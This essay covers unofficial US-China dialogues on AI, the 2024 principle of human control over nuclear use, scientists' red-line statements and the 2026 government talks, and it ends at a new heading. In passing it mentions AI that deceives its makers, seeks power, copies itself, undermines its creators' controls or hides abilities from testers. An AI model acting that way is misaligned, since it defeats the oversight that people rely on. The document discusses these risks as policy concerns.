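Many of the people who write China's AI principles and test its models also meet foreign experts in unofficial dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. Diplomats call these "track two" talks. Regular dialogues on AI began in 2019, when the American and Chinese governments had no sustained talks on AI and national security. Since then the participants have compiled a glossary and signed several warnings about severe risks. They also agreed that people, not AI, must control the use of nuclear weapons, months before the two countries' presidents endorsed the same principle.

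### The 2020 paper on barriers to cooperation

On 11 and 12 July 2019, Huw Price and Yang Liu of Cambridge ran a workshop on trust between cultures. Zeng Yi and Song Bing took part, according to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. Several participants knew of other workshops where China's progress in AI was discussed and Chinese experts were excluded. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) drew on the discussion to explain why East Asia and the West found it hard to work together. Zeng was one of its five co-authors.

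"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" calls mistrust one of the biggest barriers to cooperation and argues that misunderstanding contributes more to it, relative to real disagreement, than people usually suppose. Westerners often assumed that China cared little about data privacy, while its government was banning apps for misusing personal data. The social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, but they pictured it as a single score for 1.4 billion people. Chinese observers tended to equate the West with the United States.

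Translation added to the misunderstanding. Because Chinese has no articles, the 2017 national plan's goal for 2030 can be translated as becoming either "a primary" or "the primary" AI innovation centre of the world. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, followed the stronger reading and told an audience that China would "dominate the industries of AI".

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are deep, such as those over the relationship between the individual and the state, but argue that cooperation is still possible for two reasons. First, countries need common rules only in some areas, such as military AI that could escalate a conflict. Hospitals in different cultures may reasonably use AI under different rules. Second, people can accept the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus".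 For example, Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights even though they disagree about the place of the individual in the cosmos.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that a rule everyone can accept may be too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is more robust when several traditions support it, provided that each has substantial reasons to. Another objection is that powerful states and companies have little incentive to listen to scholars. In response, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the arms control experts who gave the United States and the Soviet Union a shared understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold War, and the Google employees whose protest led the company to leave a Pentagon project.

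These replies are only partly convincing. The paper also cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing basic values, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Its examples show that misunderstanding is common, but not that it causes more mistrust than conflicting interests do. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left power politics to later research, and that superintelligent AI would make agreement on values themselves much more important.

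The paper recommended translating more documents, holding major conferences on different continents, and setting up exchanges for young researchers. Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh started a translation series and ran further workshops. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes the third, held in December 2022, as building on the paper. Two and a half years after the paper appeared, Gabbott observed in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that it had received surprisingly little attention outside academia.

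### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution asked Fu Ying whether Brookings and the centre could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled this in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a discussion among participants from both sides. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the talks for Brookings, had feared an arms race in which each side misread the other's plans. He also hoped that AI norms would begin between two powers and then spread, as nuclear norms had.

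The first three rounds took place in Beijing, in Munich and online. The participants kept them confidential until December 2020, when Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was president of Brookings, described the results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy. The teams also discussed whether some targets, and some kinds of training data, should be off limits.

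Meserole thinks the most useful early exercise was a set of memos in which each side explained how AI systems fail. The memos made it harder for either country to justify cutting corners on the grounds that the other did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country owned it. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. They also took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each side what the other feared most.

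The glossary began because the two sides used the same words differently. For the first six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality", the teams compared definitions their governments had already published instead of writing shared ones, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports a "consensus" on 25 terms, which sounds like more agreement than a comparison would produce. It adds that the teams still disagreed about the boundary between autonomy and intelligence.

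Ryan Hass of Brookings noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributed this partly to a Chinese tradition of seeing knowledge as something people gain through experience and never complete, and partly to companies' focus on practical uses. The second reason is easier to check, while the first is hard to reconcile with the views of Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, who had warned a few months earlier that a more powerful species might eliminate humanity.

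The two institutions had held 14 rounds of dialogue by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, have paid for the work.

### Who should decide to use nuclear weapons

The principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons offers the best chance to trace an idea from these meetings to a government text. In 2020, Fu and Allen wrote about human oversight of AI weapons in general but did not mention decisions to use nuclear weapons. By spring 2024, before the first official talks on AI that May, both teams wanted humans to control the final decision and be responsible for it, according to Brookings. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision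 to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024). Two months later, Colin Kahl, the head of the American team and a former under secretary of defense, said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

Xiao and Zhu write that both institutions invited official observers and sent summaries of the talks to their governments. But the American government did not need the experts to suggest keeping a human "in the loop", because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to do so. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to talk to Beijing about limits on AI in nuclear command.

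It is still unclear why China agreed. The unofficial talks may have helped by showing Chinese officials that their own experts saw no trap in the wording, but no Chinese memo, draft or official's recollection that would prove this is public. The order of events and the reports to government make the talks' influence plausible, though Chinese leaders could have reached the same position through official talks. The promise was also fairly easy to make, since neither country had to give up a weapon. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it may sound like an easy win.

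Participants have since tried to extend the 2024 principle. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wanted a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas when AsiaOne published *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) on 17 September. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and would start by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle.

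Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that within about two weeks of his proposal, the US and Chinese governments were exploring an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Officials had probably been preparing this for longer, so the timing is poor evidence that they took the idea from Jiang. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions how useful the existing crisis line is. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023, and Freeman thinks they will always wait for instructions from the top, which may take days.

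### Statements on extinction and red lines

Other meetings have brought together scientists who fear that AI could escape control. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) treats the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Zeng and Zhang Yaqin. Singer and colleagues credit such statements and China's presence at the Bletchley summit that November with making AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, though one that still ranked below economic growth.

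In October 2023 Yao and Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Safe AI Forum supports the series, whose participants issued four statements in less than two years. The table covers signers based in mainland China and draws on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Meeting | Chinese signers | Main demands |
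|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | Coordinated global research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The same four, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tian Suning, Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Tian Tian | Red lines that no AI developer may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | The Ditchley four, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao | Emergency agreements between countries; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
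| Shanghai, July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhu Yibo, Brian Tse and others | Safety checks before and after release; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement was the most specific. Its signers wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They included people from three Chinese AI companies: Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Tian of RealAI. In Venice the participants called AI safety a "global public good" and asked how one country could check another's claims. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls, whereas earlier they had placed the danger only in the future.

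The red lines are harder to trace to a government text than the nuclear principle is. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. Zhang Yaqin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he did not name a document there.

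The dialogues may have influenced the framework that TC260 published six months after the Beijing meeting, which also discusses AI that copies itself and seeks power. But foreign researchers had described both dangers for years, so TC260 could have learned of them elsewhere. There is clearer evidence of influence at the United Nations, where the telecommunications agency ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, although the citation is not binding. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed an open letter at the UN General Assembly asking governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). As of early December 2026, governments have not done so.

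### Scientific reports and the Shanghai conferences

Chinese scientists have also helped with the International AI Safety Reports, which countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. China nominated Zeng to the advisory panel for the first full report, published in January 2025. Yao and Zhang Yaqin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries and three international organisations nominated panel members for that edition, but the experts had full control of the content. The work has had some visible use in China. In 2026, Xiao Qian argued for cooperation with Washington on cyberattacks and biological risks, two priorities she took from the report.

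The World AI Conference in Shanghai gives foreign scientists more direct access to officials. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, a member of the Party's 24-person Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. At the same conference Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI that controls its own training could go beyond human control. Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

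Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before. Who attended changed more than the number of forums. Xi came to the conference for the first time in 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill discussed open models and self-improving AI at the organization's forum there.

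### Was mistrust the obstacle?

The record since 2020 lends less support to one half of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' argument, that mistrust is the main barrier to cooperation. If it were, the talks should have built trust before producing agreement. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part in the Brookings talks for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they rest on a basis "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither China nor the United States wants an accidental war or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao also expects practical cooperation alongside competition.

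Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. American officials chose those restrictions to slow a rival, and a better translation of the 2017 plan would probably not have changed their minds, so misunderstanding does not explain the worst periods either. Trust did matter among the participants. Meserole says that keeping the early talks private and leaving time for side conversations and dinners helped build it.

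The claim that people can agree on practice while disagreeing on reasons has held up well. Experts with different ideas about intelligence and about each other's governments accepted the same nuclear principle. At UNESCO, delegates similarly dropped the word "harmony" but kept coexistence with nature. However, Jiang's worry about "meaningful human control" is Wong's objection applied to a new case. Two countries may have agreed on a phrase but not on a practice, and until they define the phrase, neither can show that the other has broken the agreement.

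### Doubts and replies

The same few people attend many of the dialogues. All four Chinese signers at Ditchley signed again in Beijing and Venice, and eight of the twelve who signed in Venice had signed in Beijing. After the first official talks, Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, called for a wider range of participants. Xiao replies that the participants are only part of a larger group, because Tsinghua draws on nearly 30 experts who also meet among themselves. Regular attendance is also useful, since newcomers would have to build the relationships Meserole describes from the beginning. Some newer meetings do involve a wider range of people. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed an exchange among scientists that May, has contributors from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei.

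Chinese academics are also less free than their foreign counterparts. Staff at public universities generally need approval for work trips abroad, and few would sign a statement that their leaders had ruled out. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what they privately think than of what officials will tolerate, which may be what a foreign government most wants to know. Xiao argues that the lack of official status is an advantage because scholars can lay the groundwork for talks that governments are not ready to hold.

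Some Western critics think the dialogues give a misleading picture of China. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, accepts that Chinese experts on severe risks do real work but finds that they have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. The dialogues could improve the standing of Tsinghua's experts abroad and give China a reputation for caution without changing what the ministries do. Xiao answers that the concern about severe risks is shared, and that she has seen experts on both sides express it whatever their politics. Both claims can be true, because Chinese experts can be sincere and still have little influence at home.

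The Chinese side is suspicious too. China's official position is that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and in September 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI down as "fearmongering". Chinese officials who worry about what Americans learn from talks have some reason to. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials as saying that official discussions of AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Unofficial meetings can give both sides similar insight into each other. Some of this exchange is the purpose of the meetings, since each country is safer if it knows that the other understands how its systems might fail.

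Hass, a former government official, says he often hears doubts that people without official posts can achieve anything. Edelman, another former official, replies that governments have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so they need outsiders to try out ideas. Governments can then adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. That freedom makes the meetings safer to hold but gives officials little reason to record where an idea came from.

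## Government talks and the influence of experts

The Chinese and American governments have agreed on very little about AI, and each agreement can be stated in a sentence or two. Scholars at Chinese universities and institutes had often called for similar steps beforehand. The table shows the official record alongside these scholars' publicly visible role.

| When and where | What governments did | Visible part of Chinese experts |
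|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm | The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI attended |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | The United States and China held their first official talks on AI, without a joint statement | Very little |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue had reached the same principle by that spring |
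| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI | Several scholars had publicly asked for talks |
| Shanghai, 16 July 2026 | The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, opened | Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen took part in its forum |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue by November | Two scholars had proposed ways to report incidents in May |
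| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested a narrower step |

### Geneva and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials first gave the subject a "cold shoulder", partly because they resented American controls on chip exports. Gewirtz thinks the officials changed their minds because other countries expected the two powers to lead and because China had little to lose by talking, and he does not include scholars' influence among the reasons.

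Chinese technical experts also seem to have been absent from the talks in Geneva. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that the Americans brought technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who complained about the export controls. McGuire led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, so his account is informed but comes from the American side. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes the delegations similarly and concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

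Chinese experts judge the Geneva talks more favorably. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls them "a cautious but meaningful step". Three research assistants, writing in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), describe the exchange in standard diplomatic language as in-depth, professional and constructive. None of them mentions who attended. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory were both testing models by the time of the talks, so China had engineers who could have discussed the technical risks.

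A second round never took place. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Vice President JD Vance and other officials mocked the idea of AI safety, and Gewirtz says that Washington no longer wanted the talks. The scholars contributed mainly by continuing to meet during this period, and Tsinghua and Brookings had been discussing the subject for more than six years when officials returned to it.

### A new model restarts the talks

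Anthropic's Claude Mythos model changed officials' minds in 2026. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, but later worried that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Matt Sheehan, speaking on ChinaTalk as the May summit opened, thought the American side had put AI on the agenda.

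Chinese experts had already made proposals, which the newsletter AI Safety in China collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official talks to resume. Two days before the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested narrower work on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reports and early warnings, but only on equal terms, and wrote that China would not let itself be "passively" brought under American rules for assessing risk.

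The presidents agreed only that their governments would talk. China's foreign ministry gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Their teams considered sharing information on risks and warning each other of threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports. Within a week, the two governments announced the channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

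The incident channel closely matches what Xiao and Cai had asked for four months earlier. But hotlines have been a familiar response to dangerous weapons since the Cold War, so officials could have thought of one without academic advice. Xiao's other suggestions, on tests, exercises and terms, do not appear in the published agreement. The experts claim little credit. Sun calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks, and the Fudan researchers write that the leaders were "personally driving the agenda". This modesty is also weak evidence about their influence, because Chinese scholars would be unwise to claim more in public.

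The US and Chinese governments used different names for what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A Chinese official who knows the usual meaning of "superintelligence" might think an "SI incident" was much more serious than a problem such as a hacked chatbot.

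### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government included this point in any written statement released after the talks. The public accounts are vaguer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and that China, in its account, called for AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military commitment would work.

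If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement goes further than Tsinghua's experts had thought realistic. In June, Sun had suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, and wanted unofficial dialogues to work out which ones. He advised against rushing into substantive military talks. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would be "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI anywhere else.

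Bessent's wording may reconcile all this, because "involved" requires so little. A commander who launches a swarm of drones and lets them choose targets for six hours has been involved in the decision. Tsinghua's team proposed five levels of autonomy for weapons in 2020, and a similar scale could specify how much involvement the promise requires.

### A Chinese organisation

China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and it opened a year later. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI products. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but wants to see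 a broader range of members before calling it a success.

The scholars' influence on this is hard to trace. CnAISDA, the network of institutes that represents China abroad, had proposed in its founding document that the United Nations be the main forum for AI risks. Cai's demand that AI governance include developing countries fits the organisation well, but that demand has been part of Chinese foreign policy since long before China had an AI policy. The experts' clearest role so far has been to appear at the organisation's events, where Xue and Zhou gave it some scientific credibility.

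### Traces in the leaders' own texts

Any domestic influence should appear first in Party leadership documents. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Sheehan found this clause listed alongside food, drugs and biological hazards. Four months earlier, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others had presented their red lines to senior officials. No drafts of the decision are public, so the only evidence linking the presentation to the clause is that the presentation came first.

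Universities had their most direct access to China's leaders in April 2025, when Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo on AI. Xi called there for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The State Council repeated this wording in its guidelines for "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, as Chen and Gu (2026) note in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. The State Council had already called for early-warning mechanisms for AI *anquan* in its national plan of 2017. So although CnAISDA asked for early warning in February 2025, two months before Xi did, Xi and the scholars may both have taken the phrase from older official language.

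Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 contained his first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a danger specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in the same DigiChina forum. In January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks. TC260, the standards committee, has used "inherent" for its first group of AI risks since 2024, and its drafters come partly from research institutes. The shared term is the closest match between expert drafting and Xi's own words, but it is common, and his speechwriters could have taken it from many other sources.

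Arcesati doubts that Xi means the same thing by human control as foreign safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, described preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI as part of human control. That is closer to what Chinese philosophers write about than to what engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory test for.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed how prominent safety was in the speech. Leaders used to mention it near the end or in a list with other topics. Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models and does not credit scholars with it. In Lu's view, the dangers seemed remote while the models lagged, but now that they are close to the best in the world, China needs to look responsible to win foreign customers and lead on global rules.

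In November 2026, a *Qiushi* essay on the challenges of global AI governance warned that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The order of these texts suggests that the idea spread from researchers to the Party leadership. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen wrote about it in 2021, Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin signed a statement on extinction in 2023, TC260 described the scenario in 2024, and Xi and the Party's journal took it up in 2026. But Lu's explanation would also account for this order, because researchers usually notice what a technology can do before politicians need to.

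Sheehan's conversations with people involved in TC260's 2025 framework provide better evidence. He asked them what the framework's passages on severe risk meant for policy. He recalls on ChinaTalk that they said the subject was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". Sheehan also credits groups inside China with raising these issues and winning some attention from leaders.

### Control against speed

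Other parts of the state were much more certain of their answers. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, considers the essay unusually comprehensive for China's security services. Chen put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest.

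China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports the other risks on Chen's list. He says that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, helps foreign spies gather data and changes how armies fight. He also says that Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign chatbots, and that foreign governments block China's access to technology. According to The Straits Times, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure. These accounts of the essay attribute the danger to foreign states, criminals, careless users or slow laws. They do not mention a model that acts against everyone's wishes, the case that most worries Yao and Zeng.

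This fits Chen's April essay in *Qiushi*. According to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), the essay described six threats, including foreign-backed subversion, "hegemonic coercion" and the technology contest between great powers.

The scholars would still support some of Chen's proposals. He wanted more research, faster lawmaking on AI development and use, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. Chen and the scholars could support the same platform for different reasons, but its designers would have to choose which risks it should detect, because software that finds political rumours would not help find a model that hides its abilities from testers.

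Agencies responsible for industry, by contrast, promote rapid adoption. Under AI Plus, more than 70 per cent of the relevant users should have adopted AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Chen and Gu report in the state-run Global Times that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers already use AI. They also value the core industries of the "intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan, which was the State Council's 2017 target for the core AI industry in 2030. Even if the two categories differ somewhat, reaching that figure four years early gives officials little reason to ask for a pause.

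Lee argues that Americans weigh safety against speed when they debate how fast companies should build stronger models that nobody can fully test, while in China the main tension is between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration want to protect the Party's command of information and social order, but the planning agency and the industry ministry want AI in every factory. Scientists who worry about losing control of AI are largely uninvolved in this dispute. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone in the armed forces wants restraint.

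The reaction to calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fits this description. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and other American AI leaders proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. China's foreign ministry called such proposals "fearmongering", and state media described them as a "Cold War playbook". According to Thorbecke, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese developers may need to move faster. A country that is behind has reason to distrust a pause proposed by those ahead. Yet Yao, Fu Ying and Xue had signed a call to prohibit AI that improves itself without human approval. Officials evidently tolerate warnings about AI's dangers more easily than foreign proposals to slow its development.

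Lee's division fits the Cyberspace Administration less well. The agency belongs to the control camp, but it also supervises TC260, which has written more about AI escaping human control than any other official body in China. Lee concedes that the boundary between the camps is unclear. The Chinese word for "controllable" (可控) makes them even harder to distinguish because, as Arcesati notes, it can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

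Sheehan explains the same facts as a sequence in which Chinese regulators first "control" the political effects of a new technology, then "harness" it for the economy, and finally "govern" its wider harms. With the internet, these stages took well over a decade. With AI, the first ran from 2021 to 2023, AI Plus belongs to the second, and the 2026 rules on companion chatbots mark the start of the third. If Sheehan is right, the scholars may soon have more influence, but Lee's view implies that they will remain outside the main argument. The mandatory standard on AI agents that TC260 is drafting will be an early test, because an emergency shutdown requirement would burden companies and has little to do with political content.

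An essay in Lawfare is more pessimistic about the scholars, arguing that no group in China puts independent pressure on AI policy, so Chinese negotiators will arrive with a more unified position than Americans. That is probably true of the position they present, but officials do disagree before it is settled, and an adviser can matter most during that period. Sheehan, for example, heard from some contacts that the bureaucracy considered Mythos an ordinary cyber problem, and from others that officials seemed badly shaken by it.

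### Would Chinese leaders negotiate in good faith?

McGuire argues that, at least under present conditions, China would be unlikely to keep a serious agreement on AI, and that nobody could verify one. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that they treat safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology. His main evidence is the Geneva talks. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which strong powers protect their advantages, and that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests.

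He therefore recommends "maximum pressure". By closing the gaps in its export controls, the United States could extend its lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries.

Chinese experts give some support to the first part of this argument. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which comes close to admitting that the Chinese side links safety and chips. But China's response to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip points the other way. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities held up the purchases because they feared dependence on an American supplier. If China wanted safety talks mainly as a way to get chips, it would probably have accepted them. McGuire could answer that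 China wants the most advanced chips and the machines to make them, which were not on offer.

His remedy is harder to defend than his diagnosis. He writes that any agreement would be impossible to verify, but also that China, if it were far behind, would comply for fear of detection. Both can be true only if American AI becomes good enough to catch violations, which he expects but does not demonstrate. Pressure also hampers safety work, since Chinese developers already say that chip shortages limit their tests. A longer lead only postpones the problem. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, points out that a country nine months behind will have its own Mythos in nine months, and criminals anywhere might exploit it.

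Singer draws the opposite lesson from Geneva because he thinks China has changed since then. Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Singer wants the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models, including the use of "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. They would share neither the prompts that extract sensitive data nor specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

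The two Americans, McGuire and Singer, disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept a dialogue confined to safety and reject any trade of chips for safety promises. They differ over what to expect from the talks and what to do alongside them. The evidence so far supports McGuire's view that China would refuse limits that kept it behind. Singer's plan does not need such limits, or much good faith, because Americans are safer if a Chinese laboratory learns to find a dangerous ability before release, even if it does so entirely for its own reasons.

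The main difficulty with Singer's plan is technical, since learning to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan, who also favours talks on testing, says specialists disagree about how serious this is, but after talking with them he believed that fairly general information is safe to share.

### Obstacles on the American side

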